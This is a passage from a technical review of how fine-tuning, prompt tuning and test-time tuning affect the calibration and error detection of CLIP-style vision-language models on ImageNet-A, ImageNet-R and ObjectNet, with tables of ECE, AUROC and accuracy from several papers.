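Full fine-tuning changes all the weights of the image network and usually replaces the class prompts with a linear layer. Prompt tuning leaves both of CLIP's networks frozen. It replaces the words around the class name, such as "a photo of a", with a few vectors and trains those on a small number of labelled images. Adapters are small extra components trained to change the output of the frozen networks. Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the prompt separately for each test image, without labels.

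All of these can push the logits further apart. At CLIP's usual scale of 100, a change of 0.01 in a similarity moves a logit by 1. If a picture has logits of 27 for "candle" and 25 for "lantern", the confidence in "candle" is 88%. Prompt tuning can move the vector for "lantern" away from the picture's vector, which stays fixed. If their similarity falls from 0.25 to 0.23, the confidence in "candle" rises to 98%. Fine-tuning can also move the picture's vector, and it can lengthen the linear layer's weights, which scales up the logits as a lower temperature does.

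*Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* traces the miscalibration of adapted CLIP models to the range of the logits, which is the highest logit minus the lowest. Training on labels keeps rewarding wider gaps between logits even after the model has learned the right answers. Earlier work on supervised networks had attributed miscalibration to the length of the logit vector instead. But if all the logits are positive, adding 10 to each one makes the vector longer without changing any probability. Multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 increases both their range and the model's confidence. In the paper's measurements, adaptation had shortened the logit vectors of badly calibrated models but increased their range.

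The range of the logits is better seen as a sign that they are stretched than as the cause of overconfidence. Confidence depends mainly on the gap between the top class and its closest rivals, which usually grows with the range but doesn't have to. For example, logits of 27, 25 and 17 have a range of 10, and logits of 27, 25 and 7 have a range of 20, but both give 88% confidence.

### Fine-tuning on ImageNet

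Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed figures for full fine-tuning in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*. They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with five methods and tested the resulting models on all three hard sets. Few other papers report calibration separately for ObjectNet.

Standard fine-tuning starts the linear layer from CLIP's text vectors and trains it together with the image network. LP-FT first trains the linear layer alone, then the whole network. FLYP keeps CLIP's original contrastive loss and turns the class names into captions. Lipsum-FT adds a penalty to the usual loss to preserve the link between images and text. CaRot, the team's own method, builds on FLYP. All figures in the table are percentages.

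| Method | ImageNet-R, accuracy | ImageNet-R, ECE | ImageNet-A, accuracy | ImageNet-A, ECE | ObjectNet, accuracy | ObjectNet, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 77.7 | 5.4 | 50.0 | 9.7 | 54.2 | 7.8 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 70.1 | 11.6 | 44.0 | 30.0 | 52.6 | 27.5 |
| LP-FT | 72.8 | 6.1 | 49.3 | 20.5 | 54.5 | 21.2 |
| FLYP | 71.4 | 9.7 | 48.5 | 24.4 | 54.9 | 23.8 |
| Lipsum-FT | 75.9 | 4.3 | 49.9 | 12.9 | 54.4 | 13.2 |
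| CaRot | 77.7 | 5.8 | 51.6 | 12.4 | 56.6 | 10.8 |

The zero-shot model has the lowest ECE on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and only Lipsum-FT has a lower ECE on ImageNet-R. CaRot is much better calibrated than standard fine-tuning on all three sets, but no better calibrated than the zero-shot model on any of them. It is more accurate than the zero-shot model, by 1.7 points on ImageNet-A and 2.4 points on ObjectNet.

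Testing on ordinary images reveals little of this loss of calibration. LP-FT nearly tripled the model's ECE on ObjectNet, but on the ImageNet validation set it lowered ECE from 5.7% to 5.1% and raised accuracy from 68.3% to 82.5%.

### What the ObjectNet figures add

Standard fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy on ObjectNet by less than two points but raised its ECE by almost 20, so lower accuracy can't explain the increase. If the fine-tuned model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 90% on ordinary images and 80% on ObjectNet, a drop of 10 points compared with a 29-point drop in accuracy.

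The ResNet-50 filter also doesn't seem to be the main reason for the fine-tuned model's high ECE on ImageNet-A, because the model's ECE is nearly as high on ObjectNet, which wasn't filtered this way. Wrong labels in ObjectNet (an estimated 2% or so) are too rare to account for much of a 27.5% error, if that estimate is roughly right.

The filter's effect is easier to see in the zero-shot models. Oh's team tested three sizes of CLIP, and the larger ones were much more accurate on both sets.

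| Zero-shot model | ObjectNet, accuracy | ObjectNet, ECE | ImageNet-A, accuracy | ImageNet-A, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.3% | 9.0% | 23.3% | 20.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.2% | 7.8% | 50.0% | 9.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 66.6% | 8.5% | 70.8% | 6.4% |

The ECE hardly changes between the three models on ObjectNet, but it falls by two thirds on ImageNet-A. CLIP's ResNet-50 therefore seems to have particular trouble with ImageNet-A, as we would expect if the dataset's filter had selected against similar networks. The ObjectNet figures also show that a CLIP model can gain 26 points of accuracy on a hard set without becoming better calibrated on it.

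Fine-tuning harmed the calibration of the other two networks as well. Standard fine-tuning raised the ResNet-50's ECE to 30.2% on ObjectNet and 46.9% on ImageNet-A. For ViT-L/14, two tables in the paper are inconsistent about which results belong to standard fine-tuning and which to LP-FT, but both methods had an ObjectNet ECE above 25%. CaRot came closest to the zero-shot model with this network. Its ECE was 3.5% on ImageNet-R, 7.3% on ImageNet-A and 10.5% on ObjectNet, compared with 3.4%, 6.4% and 8.5% for zero-shot. It did less well with the ResNet-50, where its ECE averaged 17.1% over five shifted sets, compared with 9.6% for zero-shot and 28.0% for standard fine-tuning.

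A simple method called WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the fine-tuned and original networks, partly restores calibration. Oh and colleagues chose the proportions that gave the lowest ECE on ordinary images. For the standard fine-tuned ViT-B/16, averaging lowered the ECE from 27.5% to 15.3% on ObjectNet and from 30.0% to 15.1% on ImageNet-A. It also raised accuracy on both sets above the zero-shot model's, but the ECE was still far higher than that model's.

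### Do other fine-tuned CLIP models behave the same way?

Tu and colleagues looked at a wider range of fine-tuned CLIP models, but their two papers contradict each other. In the first version, they write that fine-tuning tends to raise accuracy and lower calibration error, although the heading above this passage calls the result a trade-off. In the extended version, with 44 fine-tuned models, they write that calibration error increased on all test sets.

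The wording of the first version is probably a slip, because there is no trade-off if a model improves in both respects. Oh's figures for the hard sets also suggest an increase. Both versions mention exceptions, in which a fine-tuned model was better calibrated than its zero-shot counterpart even without temperature scaling. These are plausible because some CLIP models trained on LAION are poorly calibrated before fine-tuning.

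An extra round of fine-tuning on ImageNet-12K, a larger set of labelled images, didn't change the pattern. It made the models better at recognising images outside their classes, so improving that skill doesn't necessarily improve calibration. The extended version also reports that LP-FT and WiSE-FT regain good calibration after temperature scaling, while FLYP remains overconfident.

### How CaRot works

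CaRot adds two terms to FLYP's contrastive loss:

loss = contrastive loss + 0.2 × ‖WᵀW − I‖² + 1.5 × self-distillation loss

W is the last layer of the image network, which maps image features into the space shared with text, and I is the identity matrix. The middle term is zero when the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1. This term discourages the image vectors from varying in only a few directions.

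Self-distillation trains the network to imitate a slower-moving copy of itself, the teacher. Both start as the original CLIP model. Every 500 training steps, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the network's. Eventually, each update combines 90% of the old teacher's weights with 10% of the network's. The self-distillation loss measures how far the network's probabilities for matching images and captions differ from the teacher's. The contrastive loss alone keeps falling as the probability of the right caption approaches 1. The teacher's probabilities give the network a less extreme target that varies with the difficulty of the image.

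Nearly all of the improvement in calibration comes from self-distillation. Averaged over the five shifted sets, the ECE was 18.4% with the contrastive loss alone and 18.0% after adding the constraint on W. Self-distillation without the constraint lowered it to 7.7%, and using both gave 7.9%. Label smoothing, which lowers the target by the same amount for every image, gave 12.6% when combined with the constraint.

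Oh and colleagues also varied the weight of the self-distillation term. The table gives the ECE in per cent.

| Weight | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 24.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 20.0 | 19.6 |
| 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 16.4 | 14.8 |
| 1.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 12.4 | 10.8 |
| 2.0 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 10.3 | 8.3 |

As the weight increases, ECE falls and then rises on ordinary images and ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, it keeps falling, although accuracy on ObjectNet barely changes once the weight is above zero. A term that simply lowers confidence on all images would produce this pattern. If the term does this, the model would be underconfident on ordinary images and still somewhat overconfident on ObjectNet at a weight of 2.0, and part of CaRot's good calibration on hard images would come from two errors that offset each other.

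Temperature scaling on ordinary images supports this reading. It lowered CaRot's ECE on ImageNet-R from 5.8% to 4.4% but raised it from 12.4% to 15.2% on ImageNet-A and from 10.8% to 13.7% on ObjectNet, as we would expect if it had raised the model's confidence. After scaling, CaRot was about as well calibrated on ObjectNet as Lipsum-FT (13.6%) and only slightly better calibrated than LP-FT (14.3%), though it was still the most accurate of the three.

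### The theory behind CaRot

Oh and colleagues derived the two extra terms from an upper bound on the calibration error under distribution shift:

error on shifted images ≤ error on ordinary images + d/σ + Δ + sampling term

The errors are average squared differences between the model's output and a well-calibrated output. Here d is the number of features, and σ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix after each feature is scaled to variance 1, which measures how much the features vary in the direction in which they vary least. Δ is the lowest combined error that any single model could reach on both kinds of image, and the sampling term shrinks as the number of training images grows.

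When σ is small, some combination of features hardly varies on ordinary images, so training gives the model little information about how to treat it. But that combination may vary on shifted images. Self-distillation is meant to reduce the error on ordinary images, and the constraint on W is meant to raise σ.

The bound is too loose to explain the results. Because every feature has a variance of 1, σ can't be larger than 1, so d/σ is at least d, the number of features, which is in the hundreds for CLIP's image vectors. The error on the left can't exceed 1, so the inequality holds for any model, however badly calibrated. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound seems loose and rely on their experiments to support it. Their proof also applies the triangle inequality to squared differences, where it doesn't hold. For example, the squared difference between 0 and 1 is 1, but the squared differences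 between 0 and 0.5 and between 0.5 and 1 add up to only 0.5.

The theorem also assumes that each feature has the same distribution on ordinary and shifted images, that every pair of features follows a two-dimensional normal distribution, and that the model's output is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature. A linear layer meets the third condition, but real image features need not meet the first two.

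Experimental support for the role of σ is mixed. In a test with 111 small networks on artificial data, a constraint like the one on W lowered the best ECE under shift from 24.8% to 17.8%. On the ImageNet test sets, the constraint made almost no difference. CaRot's success therefore strongly supports self-distillation but only weakly supports the theory.

### Tuning prompts with a few labelled images

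Prompt tuning changes far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning and usually does less harm. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* adapted CLIP's ViT-B/16 with 16 labelled images from each ImageNet class. CoOp learns one prompt for all images, and CoCoOp adjusts the prompt to each image. CLIP-Adapter adds a few trainable layers after the frozen networks, and TIP-Adapter compares each image with stored labelled examples.

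The paper's simplest remedy is sample-adaptive logit scaling (SaLS), which shrinks or stretches each image's logits until their range matches that of the zero-shot model on the same image. This amounts to a separate temperature for every image:

T = range after adaptation / range of the zero-shot logits

SaLS needs no labels and doesn't change the predicted class. If adaptation increased the range from 10 to 15, T is 1.5, so a gap of 5 between the two leading classes shrinks to 3.3 and the confidence drops from 99.3% to 96.6%. All figures below are percentages.

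| Method | ImageNet-A, accuracy | ImageNet-A, ECE | With SaLS | ImageNet-R, accuracy | ImageNet-R, ECE | With SaLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 47.7 | 8.4 | – | 74.0 | 3.6 | – |
| CoOp | 48.6 | 14.4 | 9.8 | 74.5 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| CoCoOp | 50.1 | 11.0 | 9.7 | 76.2 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 40.1 | 16.2 | 10.5 | 63.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| TIP-Adapter | 27.3 | 72.2 | 50.6 | 46.0 | 53.3 | 33.6 |

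CoOp made calibration worse on ImageNet-A but better on ImageNet-R. Both changes would follow if CoOp raised confidence on both sets and the zero-shot model was overconfident on ImageNet-A and slightly underconfident on ImageNet-R. SaLS moved the results back towards the zero-shot model's, so it helped on ImageNet-A and hurt on ImageNet-R. TIP-Adapter failed badly on both sets, with accuracy and ECE adding up to more than 99%, as they would if it gave almost every answer with full confidence.

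None of the methods in the table is better calibrated than the zero-shot model on ImageNet-A, even with SaLS. SaLS can't be expected to change this, because it takes the zero-shot range as its target and inherits any overconfidence that comes with it. With CLIP's ResNet-50, for example, it lowered CoOp's ECE on ImageNet-A from 27.9% to 22.0%, close to the zero-shot model's 21.3%. A smaller range can also make calibration worse. Halving the target range raised the average ECE of CoOp with ResNet-50 from 7.8% to 24.4% over four shifted sets.

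Two other remedies restrict the logits during training. One rescales them to the zero-shot range before computing the loss, and the other penalises logits outside that range. Rescaling during training gave CoCoOp an ECE of 6.4% on ImageNet-A, better than the zero-shot model's 8.4%, but its ECE of 5.8% on ImageNet-R was worse than the zero-shot model's. MaPLe, which tunes prompts for both the image and the text network, had an ECE of 8.6% on ImageNet-A and 2.6% on ImageNet-R without any remedy. Some forms of prompt tuning can thus make CLIP more accurate without making its calibration noticeably worse.

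### Keeping the class vectors in place

*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies a different kind of shift, to new classes. It tunes prompts on half of a dataset's classes and tests them on both halves. The tuned models were typically underconfident on the classes they were trained on and overconfident on new ones, so no single temperature would correct both.

The method adds two terms to the training loss. The margin of an image is the logit of its true class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. The first term rewards a large average margin and penalises differences in margin between images. By itself, this can backfire on new classes, because a model trained to separate its top class from the rest will also do so when the top class is wrong. The other term therefore keeps the class vectors arranged much as they were in the original CLIP:

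‖μ − μ₀‖² + ‖Σ − Σ₀‖²

Here μ is the average of the tuned class vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes their spread. The subscript 0 marks the original model's values. Individual class vectors can still move, as long as their average and overall spread stay similar.

The table gives the average ECE, in per cent, over 11 datasets using CLIP's ViT-B/16. KgCoOp is a version of CoOp that already keeps its learned prompts close to hand-written ones.

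| Method | Trained classes | With both terms | New classes | With both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.6 | – | 4.4 | – |
| CoOp | 6.4 | 2.9 | 12.5 | 4.8 |
| MaPLe | 3.2 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| KgCoOp | 6.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

The two terms lower the ECE of every tuned model. Only MaPLe with both terms has a lower ECE than the zero-shot model on both trained and new classes, and on new classes the difference is just 0.2 points. CoOp beats the zero-shot model only on trained classes, and KgCoOp only on new ones. More than half of CoOp's gain on trained classes comes from one aircraft dataset, where its ECE fell from 25.7% to 5.0%.

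Most of the benefit on new classes seems to come from the term that keeps the class vectors in place. With MaPLe on ten of the datasets, adding the margin term alone left the average ECE at about 6.2%, while adding both terms lowered it to 4.5%. (The printed average for the margin term alone is 5.09%, but the paper's figures for the ten datasets average 6.15%.) These gains are on new classes in ordinary datasets, so they may not carry over to ImageNet-A, which contains misleading photographs of familiar classes.

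### Test-time tuning rewards confidence directly

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) has no labels to learn from. It creates dozens of altered copies of a test image and adjusts the prompt by one step to lower the entropy of the predictions. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

It is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class has all the probability. Suppose the picture with 88% for "candle" and 12% for "lantern" actually shows a lantern. Its entropy is 0.37. Widening the gap between the logits from 2 to 4 lowers the entropy to 0.09 and raises the confidence in the wrong answer to 98%. With two classes, a gap of g and a confidence of p, the entropy changes with the gap at the rate

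dH/dg = −g × p × (1 − p)

This is negative for every positive gap, so lowering the entropy always means widening the gap. The true class doesn't appear in the formula, so TPT widens the gap whether the answer is right or wrong. A loss based on labels would have narrowed it for this picture.

TPT still makes CLIP more accurate, probably because a prompt that produces the same answer for all the altered copies is more likely to produce the right one. Yoon and colleagues found that TPT raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 47.8% to 52.6% but almost doubled its ECE.

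Their method, C-TPT, adds a second aim to the same step. It lowers the entropy while also increasing the dispersion of the class vectors, which tended to go with better calibration in hand-written prompts. TPT alone had bunched the vectors together. The objective to minimise is

entropy − λ × dispersion

with λ set to 20 for the shifted test sets. The table shows the ECE in per cent, starting from the prompt "a photo of a".

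| Network and test set | Zero-shot | TPT | C-TPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-A | 21.3 | 31.0 | 25.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | 2.1 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-A | 8.6 | 16.4 | 8.2 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-R | 3.6 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

C-TPT is better calibrated than TPT in every row. It has a lower ECE than the zero-shot model only with ViT-B/16, and by just 0.4 points on ImageNet-A. When Yoon and colleagues averaged the logits from four templates, the ImageNet-A result reversed, and ViT-B/16 had an ECE of 8.9% without tuning and 10.9% with C-TPT. C-TPT keeps most of TPT's gain in accuracy, with 51.6% on ImageNet-A and 76.0% on ImageNet-R for the single-prompt ViT-B/16.

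Spreading out the class vectors lowers confidence, even though vectors that are further apart allow larger gaps between logits. The optimiser may be part of the reason. C-TPT takes one step with AdamW, whose first step has nearly the same size however steep the loss is. If the dispersion term largely sets the direction of that step, the step does less to lower the entropy.

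## Are the remaining errors made with high confidence?

Some models make many of their errors with high confidence. After standard fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP's ViT-B/16 had an average confidence of about 58% or more in its wrong answers on ObjectNet, judging by the figures from Oh and colleagues. Much less can be inferred from the published calibration errors of better-calibrated models, because even a perfectly calibrated model can make confident mistakes. The ECE doesn't measure whether a model is less confident when it is wrong, which is what a user needs to catch errors.

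### Perfect calibration allows confident errors

Suppose two models classify 7,500 images, the size of ImageNet-A, and each gets 81% right. One, the flat model, gives every image a confidence of 0.81. The other, the two-level model, gives 4,500 images a confidence of 0.95 and gets 4,275 of them right. It gives the other 3,000 a confidence of 0.60 and gets 1,800 right. Each model has an ECE of zero and makes 1,425 errors.

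A user can't identify any of the flat model's errors from its confidence. With the two-level model, a user who checks the 3,000 doubtful images by hand catches 1,200 errors and can expect 95% accuracy on the remaining images. The user misses the other 225 errors, about one in six of the total, because the model made them with a confidence of 0.95. These errors are consistent with good calibration, since 5% of answers given with 95% confidence should be wrong.

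The same ambiguity affects the most accurate models. The largest Perception Encoder classifies 92.6% of ImageNet-A correctly, which leaves 555 errors. A perfectly calibrated model with that accuracy could assign every image a confidence of 0.926, making all 555 errors with high confidence. It could also assign 6,390 images a confidence of 1 and the other 1,110 a confidence of 0.5, in which case no error would have a confidence above 0.5.

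The response-rate accuracy curve, which Hendrycks and colleagues used on ImageNet-A, shows the difference. It plots accuracy against the share of images answered, starting with the most confident answers. The two-level model's accuracy is 95% up to a response rate of 60%, then declines to 81%, while the flat model's stays at 81%. Many papers instead plot the error rate, as a risk-coverage curve. The area under that curve (AURC) is 1 minus the area under the response-rate accuracy curve (AURRA).

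Both areas depend heavily on accuracy. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends on it less. In error detection, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(C_right > C_wrong) + ½ × P(C_right = C_wrong)

A value of 50% means that confidence is useless for finding errors, and 100% means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

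| | Flat model | Two-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% | 81% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Errors with a confidence of 0.95 | 0 | 225 |
| AURRA | 81% | 91.7% |
| AUROC | 50% | 77% |

A badly calibrated model can still separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly. In *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) describe a hypothetical stock-market model that is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 in its right answers and 0.4 in its wrong ones. Its ECE is 0.40, but its AUROC is 100%, and an investor who ignored every answer with a confidence of 0.4 would never lose money.

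### How confident are the errors on the hard sets?

Published accuracy and calibration figures give a lower limit on the confidence of wrong answers. If a is accuracy and c is average confidence, then

c = a × c_right + (1 − a) × c_wrong

where c_right and c_wrong are the average confidence of right and wrong answers. Since c_right can't exceed 1,

c_wrong ≥ (c − a) / (1 − a)

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, c − a equals the ECE, so the limit is the ECE divided by the error rate. The table gives this limit for the CLIP models that Oh and colleagues tested, assuming the models were overconfident at every level.

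| CLIP model | Minimum for wrong answers, ObjectNet | Minimum for wrong answers, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 17% | 19% |
| ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 25% | 22% |
| ViT-B/16, standard fine-tuning | 58% | 54% |

The actual averages are probably higher, because a model is rarely 100% confident in every right answer. If the fine-tuned model's confidence on ObjectNet averaged 95% when it was right, it averaged about 64% when it was wrong. The zero-shot limits are too low to show whether many errors had high confidence.

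AURRA is more informative, but exact values for ImageNet-A are rare. The main exception is Orhan's set of ResNeXts, whose confidence predicted errors much better after pretraining on Instagram images. Even for the largest of these models, about half of the average error rate over all response rates came from wrong answers given with higher confidence than right ones.

Two later papers test error detection with newer models. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) measures AUROC and AURC for zero-shot CLIP on datasets including ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Its method also uses an image encoder, either CLIP's own or a separate one such as DINOv2. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) tests CLIP and EVA on datasets including all three hard sets. Its selection rules use likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the evidence is if the answer is right with how probable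 it is if the answer is wrong. These rules gave the best risk-coverage curves of the methods tested and remained stable when the models answered few images. They also helped a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, so the benefit didn't depend on large-scale pretraining. If other signals can find errors that the usual confidence score misses, some confident mistakes are detectable.

Low accuracy may make CLIP's errors harder to detect. *ViLU* (2025) tested error detection for zero-shot CLIP on 13 datasets and found that a standard score based on CLIP's softmax probabilities worked worst where accuracy was low. On EuroSAT satellite images, CLIP's accuracy was 35.8% and the score's AUROC was 64.1%, while a method designed for image-text models reached an AUROC of 74.3%. CLIP's ViT-B/16 classifies only about half of ImageNet-A correctly, so error detection may be weak there too, though satellite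 images are a very different test.

Researchers disagree about whether distribution shift itself damages the ranking of predictions by confidence. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) found that ImageNet classifiers got worse at selective prediction under shift, but that their drop in accuracy could explain this. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compared models with an ideal ranking that puts every right answer first. The models fell further below this ideal as the shift grew, and the paper concludes that abstaining no longer isolated the easy images. Its tests used artificial two-dimensional data and cancer images from a hospital system absent from the training data.

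These findings are compatible, because the area between the actual and ideal curves can grow as accuracy falls even if confidence ranks the answers equally well. When confidence carries no information, the area is −a ln a, where a is accuracy, or about 9 percentage points at 90% accuracy and 31 points at 60%. Reporting AUROC on the hard sets, or comparing models at the same accuracy, would be a fairer test.

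### The ranking of 523 classifiers

The largest comparison of error detection, by Galil and colleagues, tested 523 public classifiers, but only on ordinary ImageNet images. Models with good overall accuracy had very different patterns of confident error. A ViT-L/16 with larger input images had the best AUROC, 88.5%, and EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, had the worst.

One of the ViTs reached 99% accuracy when it answered only the 47% of images on which it was most confident, and 95% when it answered 80%. EfficientNet-V2-XL did not reach 95% at any response rate, so more than 5% of even its most confident answers were wrong. Wrong labels are unlikely to be the main reason for these errors, because the ViT reached 99% on almost half the images despite them. A smaller ViT with no pretraining on a larger dataset had lower overall accuracy than EfficientNet-V2-XL but exceeded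 95% at every response rate below 50%.

The ViTs' success depended partly on their training, because ViTs trained with other recipes did much less well. The training method that helped most was distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs. It usually improved both AUROC and ECE, even when the imitated network was worse on both. The largest Plex model, which its developers designed for reliable confidence, had an AUROC of 87.7%, slightly below the best ViT's.

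ECE did not reliably indicate how well a model's confidence separated correct answers from errors, as measured by AUROC. Models with lower ECE tended to have higher AUROC, but the rank correlation across all models was only −0.44. It was −0.74 among ResNets and +0.76 among XCiTs, a family of transformers, so XCiTs with higher AUROC tended to be worse calibrated.

Temperature scaling improved AUROC for most models. It never changes the predicted class, but it can change how images rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives one picture 0.55 for "cat" and 0.45 for "lynx", and gives another 0.50 for "candle" with the rest spread evenly over 100 classes. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the confidence to 0.60 for the cat and 0.99 for the candle, reversing their order. AUROC tended to rise for models with a fitted temperature below 1 and fall for those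 with a temperature above 1. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, temperature scaling lowered the ECE but didn't bring the ranking closer to the ideal, whereas averaging several networks did.

Galil's rankings were all measured on in-distribution images, so they are not evidence that the models would rank in the same order on the hard sets. A ViT that is rarely wrong when confident on ordinary photographs could still be confidently wrong about an alligator in water or a chair on its back.

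### Does accuracy matter more than calibration?

The abstention experiment in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* favoured more accurate models over better-calibrated ones. If a user abstains on a share q of the images and the error rate among the answered images is e, the average cost per image is

cost = q × (cost of abstaining) + (1 − q) × e × (cost of an error)

Both models in a pair had the same q, so the one with fewer errors among its answered images had the lower total penalty. Changing the penalty for each error can change the size of the difference, but not which model has the lower total.

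The Google team compared eight pairs of models on ordinary ImageNet and on ImageNet-R. Five pairs differed in size within one family, and two pairs of BiT models differed in the length of pretraining. The last pair was ViT-B/32 and a more accurate but worse-calibrated ResNeXt-WSL. The more accurate model in a pair incurred a lower penalty in most settings on both test sets. The exceptions were at very high abstention rates, where the model classifies only the images it is most confident about and the ranking of its most confident predictions matters more than overall accuracy.

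Calibration matters when the user sets a confidence threshold instead of an abstention rate. If the probabilities are right, answering is worthwhile when the expected cost of an error is lower than the cost of abstaining:

(1 − confidence) × (cost of an error) < cost of abstaining

If the penalty is 10 units for an error and 1 for abstaining, the user should accept answers with confidence above 0.90. With the two-level model, the user accepts 4,500 answers and abstains on 3,000 images. The 225 errors among the accepted answers add 2,250 units and the abstentions add 3,000, for a total penalty of 5,250.

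Suppose an overconfident copy of this model gives the same answers, but with confidences of 0.99 and 0.92 instead of 0.95 and 0.60. Its accuracy, AURRA and AUROC are unchanged. All 7,500 answers now pass the same threshold, and the 1,425 errors lose the user 14,250 units, almost twice the loss from never using the model. A user who always abstained on the least confident 40% would still lose 5,250. Someone with labelled examples of the hard images could use them to set the threshold, but a threshold set on ordinary images would carry this risk.

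### What kinds of error remain?

Models may be more confident in some kinds of error than in others, and some kinds are more excusable. Peychev and colleagues sorted the ImageNet-A errors of 962 models with an automated procedure that gives each error the least serious explanation that fits. If the predicted and true classes belong to the same hand-made group of similar classes, the error is fine-grained. Otherwise, the procedure uses CLIP to check whether the picture contains something that resembles the predicted class but has no ImageNet class of its own. Next, it checks for spurious correlations, in which the model predicts an object that often appears alongside the true one, such as skis for a picture of a ski mask and mountains. The remaining errors count as unexplained model failures.

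| Type of error | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained, animals and other organisms | up to 88% | up to 47% |
| Spurious correlation, man-made objects | up to 15% | up to 6.2% |
| Total explained, best models | up to 85% | up to about half |

The percentages are shares of the errors within each group, after removing mistakes due to missing labels on ordinary ImageNet. Fine-grained errors are rarer on ImageNet-A, partly because its creators avoided very similar classes. Fine-grained errors make up a growing share of the total as models become more accurate. But even for the best models, at least half the errors on ImageNet-A have no explanation in this scheme, so the remaining mistakes are not mostly confusions between near-identical animals.

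The share of errors left unexplained may be too high. Peychev's team compared the procedure with a human panel's judgments of one model's errors on ordinary ImageNet, and the procedure did not explain 16.4% of the errors that the panel could explain. Wrong labels probably also add to the unexplained errors. Of the 962 models, 801 scored below 30% on ImageNet-A, so the results for accurate models come from a much smaller group.

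The error analysis counts types of mistake but does not report how confident the models were, and none of the other studies discussed here breaks confidence down by error type. Fine-grained errors might have low confidence, because a model can divide its probability between similar classes. Errors from misleading cues might have high confidence, because the evidence for the wrong class is strong. Hendrycks and colleagues show a picture that a classifier confidently called a banana but labelled correctly after they changed its colours. They also found that networks often labelled cars and vans as limousines, since ImageNet-A has no class for either. Dropping the other vehicle classes can inflate confidence in "limousine", so an understandable confusion could appear as a high-confidence error. Measuring confidence for each error type would test these explanations, and Peychev's team has published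 the code for sorting the errors.

### Confidence stated in words

Chat models that accept images can output a confidence level in their answers, in words or as a number, instead of a softmax probability for each class. There appear to be no published measurements of this kind of confidence on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R or ObjectNet, so the evidence comes from other visual tasks and from models at least a year old.

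Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, tested commercial and open models on images, videos and mathematical diagrams. Visual SimpleQA, a set of factual questions about pictures, is the closest of their tests to object recognition. They also used IsoBench, which presents the same problem either as an image or as text. The table gives results in per cent.

| Model | Visual SimpleQA, accuracy | Visual SimpleQA, ECE | IsoBench, ECE with images | IsoBench, ECE with text |
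|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.6 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 8.1 |
| o4-mini | 66.5 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 5.8 |
| o1 | 70.6 | 14.5 | 26.5 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.1 | 27.5 | 21.6 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 49.6 | 37.1 | 43.1 | 20.0 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were about equally accurate on Visual SimpleQA, but GPT-4.1's ECE was four times as high. Most models were also worse calibrated when they had to read the problem from an image. Xuan and colleagues credit the better results of o3 and o4-mini to training that uses images during reasoning, but the models differ in many other ways. Calibration also varied by task. The ECE of o3 was 4.7% on a test of university-level image questions but 24.2% on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems.

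*Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025) alters parts of training images to make objects more or less ambiguous, and trains a model to adjust its stated confidence about those objects accordingly. After this training, the model's stated confidence matched its correctness substantially better.

But confidence can match accuracy better on average even if the model hasn't checked the particular answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) prompted Qwen3-VL-8B to describe an image, reason about it, and rate its confidence in each step from 0 to 10. Changing parts of the written description and reasoning often had little effect on these ratings. For the visual step, the distribution of ratings stayed nearly the same in about 64–73% of cases, and in about 70–79% after training meant to improve calibration. Ratings that hardly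 change when the description does are unlikely to reveal mistakes in it.
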